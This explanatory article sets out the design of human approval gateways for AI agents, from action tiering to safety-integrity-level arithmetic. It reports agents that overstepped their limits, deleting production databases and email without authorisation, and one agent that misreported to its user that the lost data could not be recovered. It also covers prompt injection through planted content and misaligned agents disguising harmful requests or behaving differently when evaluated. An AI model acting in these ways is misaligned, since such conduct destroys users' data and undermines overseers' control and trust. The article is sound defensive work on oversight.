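# Human approval gateways for AI agents: safety-rated design and step-up authentication for privileged endpoints

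## What an approval gateway is and what it is meant to stop

An approval gateway is a service between an AI agent and the systems the agent can change. It forwards certain requests only after a person has approved them. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools and choosing the steps itself. Most of an agent's actions, such as reading files or drafting text, do little harm if they go wrong. The gateway is for the few that can be hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a database or paying an invoice.

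The full proposal has three parts. A gateway separate from the agent holds the keys to dangerous operations and uses them only after a person approves the specific request. The gateway and its approver together count as a safety function with a target of SIL 2, the second of four reliability levels for industrial protective equipment. The approver also proves their identity again for each sensitive action, a practice called step-up authentication, so that an unlocked laptop or a stolen session is not enough to approve it.

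### One deletion, with and without a gate

In April 2026 an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held live customer data. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their reservations and payments. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's servers.

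The agent deleted the volume through a tool call, a structured request to a program or service, with named arguments. A language model only produces text; the software around it recognises some of that text as a call, runs it and returns the result. Here the agent used a command line to send a short web request to Railway's API (application programming interface), the set of addresses at which a service accepts instructions from other programs. The request named an operation, "volumeDelete", and gave one argument, the volume's identifier. A privileged endpoint is an address through which a caller can do this kind of damage to data, money, access rights or equipment.

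With no approval gate, Railway's API required only a valid credential for the deletion, a secret string that shows the caller has permission. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API treated the request exactly as it would have treated one from an automated deployment script. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old, though Railway later recovered the data.

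Many agents offer a confirmation prompt inside their own software. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes one in the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running the call, saves the state of the run and waits. The application approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from where it stopped. Such a prompt on PocketOS's command line would have shown a person the deletion request, with a web address and a volume identifier beginning "3d2c42fb", but nothing to show that the volume held production data.

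An approval prompt inside the agent's software is a real control because ordinary program code enforces it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program applies the permission rules, and nothing a user writes in a prompt to the agent changes what the program allows. The weakness of this control is that it may not cover everything the agent can do. The University of Vermont points out in its guidance on Claude Code that an agent can reach a user's files through the built-in file tools or through shell commands that start other programs, and that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. The credentials are also stored on the machine where the agent runs, so any command that gets past the approval prompt can reach them.

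The separate gateway moves both the decision and the credential away from the agent. It builds on the API gateway, a common type of web server that receives every request to an API, checks who sent it, and forwards or rejects it. An approval gateway also holds some requests until a person has reviewed them. In the PocketOS case, only the gateway would have had the credential for deleting volumes. The agent would have sent its call to the gateway, which would have recognised deletion as an operation on its approval list, held the call, and shown an approver which volume it named and which customers depended on that volume. If the approver had accepted, the gateway would have attached the credential and made the call to Railway itself; otherwise, the agent would have received an error message.

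Several recent designs share this division of labour. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), the model proposes actions and a control environment outside the model authorises and executes them. In the *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), the agent submits a draft and an operator approves it through a separate administrative interface; the agent's own credentials must never suffice for that approval. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) puts a gateway between agents and all their tools, and requires human approval for disruptive changes to production systems. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source, recommends a gateway between the agent's computer and the instrument controls, because the gateway's restrictions hold whatever script or agent software is running on that computer.

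A gateway can block an action only if the agent has no other way to perform it. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent systems to an external gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The stray token created the same gap at PocketOS, where a gateway would have stopped the deletion only if no other working credential had been available.

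Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation or environment, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Railway responded by delaying deletions through the API rather than adding an approval step. These deletions now take effect only after 48 hours, and the customer can undo them until then. When an operator can make an action reversible in this way, a human approver has much less left to protect.

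### Why "confirm before acting" is not a boundary

PocketOS's project configuration and Cursor's standing instructions both included written rules against running destructive operations unasked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the model produced a text that listed the rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. Because this text is a reconstruction after the event, it is poor evidence of what caused the call. It does show that the rules were still available to the model and had not prevented the deletion.

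An instruction in a prompt is part of the text the model reads. It makes some outputs more likely, but no program checks the resulting tool call against the instruction and blocks a mismatch. Du and colleagues therefore advise treating an agent as a fallible operator, which may misread a constraint or apply it wrongly, and putting the limits in code that does not depend on the model's behaviour. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, say more bluntly that relying on rules written in ordinary language is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

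An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting messages. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she explained that the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, a routine step in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that it fits within the amount of text the model can take in. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted messages, but the database entry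 records only an attempt to delete.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) takes the episode as evidence that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person may step in too late once an agent is running. A gateway would very probably have intervened. Its rule would have been stored outside the conversation, so no summary could have erased it, and each deletion would have waited for Yue to approve or refuse it, which she could have done from her phone. This assumes that somebody had listed email deletion as a privileged operation, which few people would have thought to do for a personal inbox.

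The best-known earlier case involved Replit, whose agent builds and runs software for people who may not write code themselves. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders, with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It did so during a code freeze, when nothing may change on the live system, and despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. SaaStr says the agent had been warned eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that recovery was impossible, but he recovered the data himself.

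It is less clear that a gateway would have helped in SaaStr's case than in Yue's. The agent had direct access to a single database used for both development and production, so a gateway would have had to pick out one destructive command from development work in which clearing tables is ordinary. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an over-broad configuration that let the agent write to production, and Replit's response addressed that cause. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database at all, and changes to the database's structure go live only after the user approves them and publishes the app.

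### Where harmful requests come from

For a gateway, a harmful request is one that a fully informed approver would refuse. Some are mistakes that happen because the model misinterprets the task or, as at PocketOS, is wrong about what a command will affect.

A second source is prompt injection, in which the agent reads outside material, such as a web page or an invoice, and wrongly follows instructions in it. The sender of an invoice can then steer the recipient's agent. Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios drawn from recorded incidents. In each scenario, somebody without authority tried to get the agent to act. Among the models with complete results, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38 to 100 per cent, and the most expensive model refused only half, so buying a better model is not a dependable defence.

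The remaining source is misaligned goals. Training may have left the model pursuing something that neither its user nor its developer wants. This source is the hardest for an approver to detect, because a capable model with such a goal would have reason to make its request look routine. An agent that makes an honest mistake doesn't try to hide it, although it may describe the request just as confidently.

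The gateway holds a request regardless of which of these produced it. Automatic rules could stop some of these requests without a human. Kodathala's gateway uses only rules, which check which user is behind a call, which tools that user may use and which arguments are allowed. With it in place, none of the eight attacks succeeded against any model. In a separate set of simulated banking tasks, it blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced, including payments, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. A first payment to a new recipient may be fraud or a plumber's bill, and a rule cannot distinguish the two because the difference lies in what the account holder intended.

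Kodathala acknowledges a further gap in rules of this kind. If an injected instruction takes effect while the agent is acting for an authorised user, the resulting call has that user's authority and is constrained only by the limits on that user. For example, if the owner may delete databases, so may the agent. Only someone who knows what the owner is trying to do can tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one, which is the argument for requiring human approval. Neither rules nor human approval helps against a series of individually acceptable steps that add up to something harmful, or against damage done through an endpoint that nobody listed.

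### How common approval is, and the objection to it

Asking a person for approval is already normal practice. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 let the user approve or reject individual operations while the agent runs. Sixteen let the user set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 accepted written rules. None relied on a language model alone to judge safety. By August, Yan was describing coding agents that combine fixed rules with automated review by a model, so people may already be making a smaller share of these decisions. The figure of 15 includes any user approval during a run, even through prompts inside the agent's own software, so it does not show how many systems put the decision in a separate service.

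The standards also leave much of the design open. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used convention for connecting agents to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require any particular form of interaction. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, goes further for risky or irreversible actions by calling for explicit human approval, which the gateway enforces before the agent can execute them.

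The main objection is that people tire and work slows. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task, such as reorganising a program's login module, can set off dozens of approval prompts, each of which interrupts the developer's other work. After seeing many harmless requests, people check new ones less closely, which is known as approval fatigue. If an agent makes 200 privileged requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, an approver who sees every request will meet a harmful one about once every fifty days, among about 10,000 harmless ones. The agent also has to stop at each request until somebody answers.

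## Choosing which agent actions must wait for a person

An operator can reduce both the fatigue and the waiting by sending a person fewer requests, as long as the dangerous ones are still sent. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, so if it had been free to choose what to submit for approval, it would probably have judged the deletion harmless and not submitted it.

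### Listing and scoring the actions

The list should start from what the agent's credentials permit, because the agent's task is a poor guide to what it can do. Nobody at PocketOS would have listed volume deletion for an agent working in staging, yet the agent found a token that allowed it. For every credential the agent can reach and every tool it can call, the operator lists the operations that change something or reveal sensitive data. Reading sensitive data belongs on the list because nobody can take back a leaked password or medical record.

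The operator then scores each operation on how reversible it is, how much harm it could do and who would bear that harm. Reversibility depends on whether somebody can restore the earlier state, and how quickly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. An operation is also hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

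How much harm an action could do depends on the worst arguments the endpoint will accept, since an agent that has gone wrong may not send typical ones. IMDA lists several factors that increase the potential harm, including use in a field that tolerates little error, access to sensitive data, and permission to write as well as read.

Yan records who bears the harm, separating actions that affect only the user's own environment from those that also affect other people, money or the physical world. An operator can accept a risk to its own test servers, but it has less right to accept one for its customers. The people whose data was in the PocketOS database had no say in how the company configured its agent.

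Dayos, a Singapore automation company, did a similar exercise before it let an agent handle internal IT requests. According to IMDA, the company scored every type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It rated about 60 per cent of tickets low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must sign off the repair. The agent does not touch the last 10 per cent, which includes production deployments and changes to permissions.

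Dayos counts password resets among the fully reversible tickets, which is questionable. An administrator can reset a password again in seconds, but if the first reset went to an impostor, nothing can undo what the impostor read or sent in the meantime. The score should reflect the consequences of an action as well as the setting it changes.

### Deny, allow, notify or ask

The scores lead to one of four outcomes. The gateway refuses a denied action no matter who requests it, and forwards an allowed one immediately. It forwards a "notify" action immediately too, but tells an operator. An "ask" action waits for an approver. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* reserves notification for medium-risk actions and requires approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. Notification is useful only if somebody can read the message and reverse the action before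 the harm spreads, so it suits restarting a test server much better than making a payment.

The order in which the gateway checks its rules can determine whether it blocks a request. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends requests that match neither to a person. For example, one rule might allow every operation on test systems while another denies any change to the agent's own permissions. A request to change those permissions on a test system matches both. If the gateway checked the allow rule first, it would forward the request without reaching the deny rule. Checking deny rules first also keeps forbidden requests away from approvers, who might approve one by mistake. Yan's prototype gateway provides the same protection by applying the most restrictive matching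 rule.

Some requests will match no rule, because software suppliers add operations and agents can discover new tools while they run. If the gateway allowed these requests by default, any operation missing from the list would run without approval. Yan's prototype prompts the user when a rule is missing, while the sample policy in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* refuses the request. According to LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a third-party summary of Singapore's framework, the gateway should also refuse when no approval policy exists or the approvers are unreachable. Prompting is reasonable where the approver knows the system well enough to assess a new operation on the spot. Refusal is safer on production systems because the operation goes back to whoever maintains the list, who can score it without an agent waiting.

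People who write such rules tend to overuse "ask". Yan had 35 people without software backgrounds each set four rules, one for spending money, one for sending or publishing information, one for deleting things and one for reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves each decision to a person when the action comes up, so an operator who puts most endpoints in that tier will have the long queue that the scoring was meant to prevent.

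### Eight requests from one cloud-operations agent

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* covers agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. It sorts their tools into tiers, according to whether they observe, propose a change, act directly or destroy something, with different outcomes for development, staging and production. The table applies those tiers to eight requests. The rows on zero copies and stored passwords follow separate rules in the same framework.

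| Request | Main consideration | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a service's logs | Changes nothing | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Propose a configuration change for review | Takes effect only when a person accepts it | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Restart a service | May interrupt users briefly | Allow | Notify | Ask |
| Increase a service from four copies to six | Easy to reverse, but costs money | Allow | Notify | Ask |
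| Reduce a service to zero copies | Takes the service offline | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Delete a service | May be slow to rebuild | Ask | Ask | Deny |
| Delete a storage volume | May destroy the only copy of the data | Ask | Ask | Deny |
| Read a stored password or key | Nobody can undo the disclosure | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Reading logs is harmless only because the framework has its log tools remove passwords and personal data before they return anything. An agent that is denied a deletion in production can still propose it as a change to the configuration files, which a person reviews and merges. The operator can restore the earlier configuration from the files' history, but not the contents of a deleted volume. The ban on reducing a service to zero copies is stricter than some teams will want in development, where switching off idle test services saves money.

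The gateway must determine the environment from the resource that the request targets. At PocketOS, the agent was working in staging. A gateway that applied the staging column for that reason would at least have asked someone to approve the deletion, but that person might have approved it because it looked like test work. A gateway that looked up the volume would have found production data and blocked the deletion.

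The sample policy in the same paper also shows why the default matters. One of its rules sends a production restart to an approver, but no rule permits a restart in development. The gateway therefore refuses a development restart by default, although the tiers would allow it. This gap delays a developer, but if the default were "allow", a missing production rule would let the agent restart live services without anyone's approval.

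### When the arguments change the tier

A tool's name is often not enough to determine whether a request needs approval. For example, the same tool is used to go from four copies to six and from four to zero. Similarly, an operator might have the gateway forward refunds of up to 100 dollars and hold larger ones for approval. IMDA also gives a payment above a predefined amount as an example of a step that needs approval.

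Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, provide a notation for such rules:

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, Π is the set of policies, d is the decision and Γ is the list of obligations attached to that decision. Both refunds could receive the decision "permit". For the smaller one, the only obligation might be to add an entry to the audit log. For the larger one, the gateway would also have to obtain human approval before forwarding the call.

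This kind of rule works only if it handles the argument the same way the endpoint does. Many payment services take amounts in cents, so a rule written in dollars would treat a 20-dollar refund as 2,000 dollars and hold it needlessly. A rule written in cents for an endpoint that takes dollars would let large refunds through. The rule also needs a limit on the daily total, since an agent could otherwise pay out 20,000 dollars a day without review by making 200 refunds of 100 dollars each.

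### How well a model can sort the tools

An agent connected to many services may have hundreds of tools, and an operator may want a language model to sort them. Yan tested this on tools offered through the Model Context Protocol. Three people labelled 120 tools by what each could do, such as read, delete, send or spend, and a tool could have several labels. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, was given the same information as the people: each tool's name, description and input format. Yan used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 for the test.

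The model's full set of labels matched the human set for 69.0 per cent of those 100 tools, and its label for the main action matched for 90.0 per cent. Simpler methods did worse. Across all 120 tools, a search for keywords such as "delete" produced the full set for 43.3 per cent, against 72.5 per cent for the model. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably do better on an ordinary collection.

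The 90 per cent figure is the less useful one for safety because it ignores missing secondary labels. If a tool mainly updates records but can also delete them, a model that labels it only as an updating tool gets the main action right, but a rule against deletion will not apply. Nobody will complain about the missing label until the tool does damage. Wrongly labelling a harmless tool as able to delete causes an unnecessary prompt or refusal, which somebody will notice and correct.

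Yan measured both errors by simulating a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending the model's low-confidence answers to a person reduced the dangerous errors only to 11 per cent and raised the needless interruptions to 7 per cent. The model's confidence was high for most of its mistakes, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels from one run to another.

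These percentages count tools, so the share of dangerous requests that would get through could differ from 14 per cent. The prototype stores and reuses each label, so one wrong label exempts every call to that tool. The model also classifies a tool by its general abilities, without the arguments of a particular call, so it cannot tell a small refund from a large one. Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which a malicious supplier could write. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

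A model can still produce a useful first draft of the list. The person checking it should spend most of the time on the tools the model marked as harmless, because that is where the dangerous errors are. Even the 538 tools from which Yan drew the test set would be few enough to review once and recheck when a supplier changes one.

### Legal duties and official advice

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to intervene or press a stop button, decide against using the system, and disregard, override or reverse its output. This summary of the article comes from the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

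None of those powers requires an overseer to approve each action beforehand. A gateway would help an overseer refuse an action, but a company would still need a way to stop the agent and deal with what it had already done. The Act's categories determine whether an agent is high-risk, so an agent that restarts web servers does not become high-risk merely because its mistakes are expensive. A company has to check the current text of the Act for those categories and for the date when the oversight duty applies to its system.

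Singapore's framework is a set of recommendations. IMDA calls it a living document and revised it in mid-2026 after comments from more than 60 companies. It recommends human approval in four situations:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
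- actions beyond a limit that the user has set, such as purchases above a certain amount

Taken literally, the item on irreversible actions would require approval for every email and every 20-dollar refund. IMDA's own example of a payment threshold suggests that the size of the harm also matters. The item on unusual behaviour is harder to implement than a list of endpoints, because the gateway needs a record of what is normal for the agent.

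The six security agencies recommend requiring human approval before an agent carries out any high-impact action, though they tell readers not to treat their document as legal advice. They list system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records as points for review. A request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person approves it, since an agent or an attacker could otherwise erase evidence of an earlier action. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on high-impact and sensitive actions in July.

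In the joint guidance, the agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this strictly would deny its agents most privileged endpoints and have little use for an approval gateway. The advice on approval is for organisations that give their agents more power. A contract can make either recommendation binding, for example if a customer requires its suppliers to follow the guidance.

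### Whether a good record should earn fewer approvals

Bengio and colleagues argue that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long, complex sequences of them. They recommend requiring approval at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The operator can relax these requirements as the agent demonstrates reliability. The security agencies give similar advice for deployment in general, recommending that operators widen an agent's access in stages and withdraw it after failures.

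The argument for letting agents act without approval is strong when the action is reversible. If an agent restarts the wrong test server, someone can restart it again, and the operator learns something about the agent's error rate with little harm done. Removing routine requests from the queue also leaves the approver more attention for the rest. According to Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should be escalated to people.

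A good record is much weaker evidence than it looks that an agent can safely take irreversible actions without approval. An agent that makes 200 privileged requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, makes 6,000 requests in a 30-day trial. The chance that none of them is harmful is (1 − 1/10,000)^6,000, or about 55 per cent. An operator who dropped approval after one clean month would therefore be more likely than not to drop it for this agent.

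A convincing trial takes much longer. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one request in 10,000 is harmful, the operator needs about 30,000 requests in a row without a harmful one, which takes 150 days at 200 requests a day. If only ten of the daily requests are irreversible and the operator counts only those, the trial takes more than eight years. The calculation assumes that the agent and its surroundings stay the same. A new model or tool makes the old record less relevant.

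Some sources of harm may not show up in the record. An attacker who plants instructions in an invoice can wait until the approvals have stopped. The security agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so good conduct in a trial may not continue after it. Summer Yue's agent had a good record until she moved it to her real inbox.

The agencies' advice on high-impact actions contains no exception for agents with a good record. The agencies do not discuss such agents directly, but they advise organisations to prioritise reversibility and containing risk over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. If an operator relaxes the approval rule for an irreversible action, a failure that reveals the mistake will already have caused the loss the rule was meant to prevent.

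The strongest objection to this argument is that approval may be less useful than it implies. If approval fatigue leads people to accept harmful deletions too, requiring approval adds delay and very little protection. Its value depends on how often approvers catch harmful requests, which an operator can measure. A low catch rate would be a reason to improve the review or deny the action rather than remove the approver, which would leave the agent's judgement as the only check.

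An operator can often shorten the queue by changing the action rather than trusting the agent more. For example, the operator can delay deletions, as Railway did, or let the agent delete only volumes that it created that day and that hold no customer data. Either change makes the worst outcome less severe however the agent behaves, so the operator can move the action to a lower tier based on its score alone.

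## Setting the safety target and deciding whether it is SIL 2

No gateway will stop every harmful request, so for the actions that still need a person's approval, the operator has to decide how often the gateway may let one through. Engineers who protect chemical plants and railways have a method for this. They set the highest accident rate they will accept, estimate how often the danger would arise without protection, and use those two figures to calculate how reliable the protection has to be.

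The parent standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 for protective systems that use electrical or programmable equipment. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) recounts that many engineers in the 1980s doubted whether programmable controllers could safely replace hard-wired relays, because software faults could stay hidden for long periods and later changes could add new ones. An approval gateway raises the same concerns, as well as concerns about the human decision it depends on.

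### The parts of a safety function

A safety-instrumented function (SIF) is separate from normal control. It detects a dangerous condition and brings the system to a safe state. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) gives the example of a pressure vessel. A sensor measures the pressure, a "logic solver" (here a programmable controller) compares it with a limit, and a "final element" (here a shutdown valve) closes if the pressure is too high.

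The vessel also has an ordinary control system that keeps the pressure steady. A fault in that system is one of the dangers the SIF guards against, so the two should not fail together. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) reports that IEC 61511 strongly recommends separating them completely, including their sensors, computers, valves and power supplies.

An approval gateway has a counterpart for each part:

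| Part | Pressure vessel | Approval gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment at risk | The vessel | The databases, accounts and servers behind the privileged endpoints |
| Normal control | The pressure controller | The agent |
| Demand | The pressure passes the limit | A harmful request arrives |
| Sensor | The pressure gauge | The code that reads the request and looks up what it would affect |
| Logic solver | The programmed limit | The gateway's rules and the approver |
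| Final element | The shutdown valve | The code that attaches the credential and forwards the call |
| Safe state | Valve closed | Request not executed |

The final element fits best because only the gateway holds the credential, so if it crashes or loses its network connection, nothing happens at the endpoint. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends the same property for physical machines, whose interlocks and emergency stops should still work if the model, the network or the agent's software fails. At Argonne's X-ray source, Du and colleagues want out-of-range requests refused before they reach the hardware, but they leave final authority with the existing machine-protection systems and the human operator's override. A gateway in front of physical equipment therefore supplements those systems and does not replace them.

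An approval gateway has no good equivalent of a sensor such as a pressure gauge, because no instrument can measure whether the account holder wanted to pay a new recipient. The approver has to infer that from the facts the gateway can look up. If the approver relies on the agent's own explanation, the safety function depends on information from the system it is supposed to guard against.

The approver is also an unusual logic solver, since a person may answer the same request differently at different times. The standards do not rule out using a person in this role. ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), notes that IEC 61508's definition of a safety function explicitly includes non-technical measures. Lundteigen, however, classes people following procedures as "organizational safety", which complements technical safety. Her tank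 example also includes a purely mechanical relief valve, which has no safety integrity level because the standards do not cover its design, although engineers count the protection it provides. An operator could treat the approver the same way, rating the gateway's software and counting the person as a separate layer of protection.

"Request not executed" is a safe state only when doing nothing is safe. If an agent asks to revoke a leaked key or add servers during an outage, a refusal prolongs the harm. A refusal halfway through a sequence can also leave a system in a worse condition than finishing the sequence or never starting it. In such cases the operator needs a different safe state. For example, the operator could allow key revocation in advance or have the approver judge the whole sequence before its first step.

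IEC 61508 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A lost customer database is a borderline case, though ISO/IEC adds that safety functions also reduce the risk of serious economic consequences. An operator can apply the arithmetic to any loss it can count, but calling the result a SIL uses the term loosely if the gateway protects only data or money.

### Four levels and two measures

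A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands of required reliability for a safety function. Each band has two definitions, and which one applies depends on how often the function has to act. Lundteigen gives both, and the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) adds the risk reduction for each band.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand) |
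|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | Over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | Over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function fails when it has to act. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD, and it is how many times less often the harm happens with the function in place. Both apply in low-demand mode, when the function has to act about once a year or less. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs counts a function that has to act exactly once a year as low demand, while Lundteigen counts it as high demand.

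The measures differ because of how equipment fails. A shutdown valve that has to close once in ten years may sit broken for months without anyone being harmed, so what matters is the chance that it works on the day. If the valve has to close every week, a fault will probably meet a demand before anyone repairs it. The IEC therefore equates the rate of dangerous failures in high-demand mode with the rate of hazards, according to an extract in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*

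A higher SIL also brings stricter requirements for hardware, software development, procedures and tools, which Lundteigen gives as a reason for having levels as well as probabilities. This matters for a gateway because software does not wear out. If a rule is missing, the gateway fails on every request that needs the rule until somebody adds it. The standards call this a systematic failure. A PFD describes such a fault poorly, and careful specification, review and change control do more to prevent it.

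### The target for 200 requests a day

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a common way of setting the target. It starts with the frequency of an initiating event, such as a valve closing by mistake, and multiplies it by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, writes the simplest version as:

w(HE) = w(IE) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

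Here w(IE) is the frequency of the initiating event, each p is one layer's probability of failure, and w(HE) is the frequency of the hazardous event if every layer fails. In Lundteigen's tank example, an outlet valve closes by mistake once a year. A SIF that fails once in 100 demands and a relief valve that fails once in ten reduce the frequency of dangerous overpressure to once in 1,000 years.

For the agent that makes 200 privileged requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, the initiating event is a harmful request:

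200 × 365 × 1/10,000 = 7.3 demands a year

Suppose that the operator will tolerate one harm in 100 years, or 0.01 a year, and that the gateway with its approver is the only layer. The highest acceptable PFD is then:

0.01 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 0.00137

The risk reduction factor is 730, so the gateway and approver together may miss at most one harmful request in 730. This factor falls within the low-demand band for SIL 2.

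This calculation does not count the agent's safety training as a further risk reduction. In the LOPA that Lundteigen describes, a normal control system can count for at most a tenfold reduction, and for none if it caused the initiating event. Here the agent causes that event by sending the harmful request. The figure of one in 10,000 also already reflects the training, because any harmful action that the training prevented never became a request.

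The tolerable rate is a choice, and it affects the target as much as the number of demands does. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. An operator who applied that limit to the same agent would need a risk reduction factor of 73,000. One harm in 100 years may suit a company risking its own data, but if 100 companies each accept that rate, together they will suffer an average of one harm a year.

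A company that meets the limit may still have to reduce the risk further. The British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" requires a company whose risk lies between unacceptable and broadly acceptable to keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A narrower token costs so little that this principle would usually require one, whatever the result of the calculation.

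### Why the hourly measure gives SIL 1

At 7.3 demands a year, the gateway is in high-demand mode, so the PFD column does not determine its level. A year has 8,760 hours, and the tolerable rate of 0.01 harms a year becomes:

0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour

That is SIL 1, narrowly missing SIL 2, which requires less than one dangerous failure in about 114 years. The result would be the same if the gateway were classed as continuous mode because it checks every privileged request, since continuous mode uses the same hourly column.

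Even at the lower level, the gateway and approver may still miss only one harmful request in 730. The PFD column measures how much the protection reduces the harm, while the hourly column sets how rare the harm must be with the protection in place. The two columns roughly agree at one demand a year, where a PFD of 0.01 produces one harm in 100 years, but they diverge as demands become more frequent.

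A requirement for "SIL 2" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the mode. If a supplier used the PFD column for this agent, a gateway at the weak end of SIL 2 would let a harmful request through about every 14 years, and one at the strong end about every 137 years. To meet SIL 2 on the hourly measure, the gateway and approver would have to miss fewer than about one harmful request in 830, slightly stricter than the target of one in 730.

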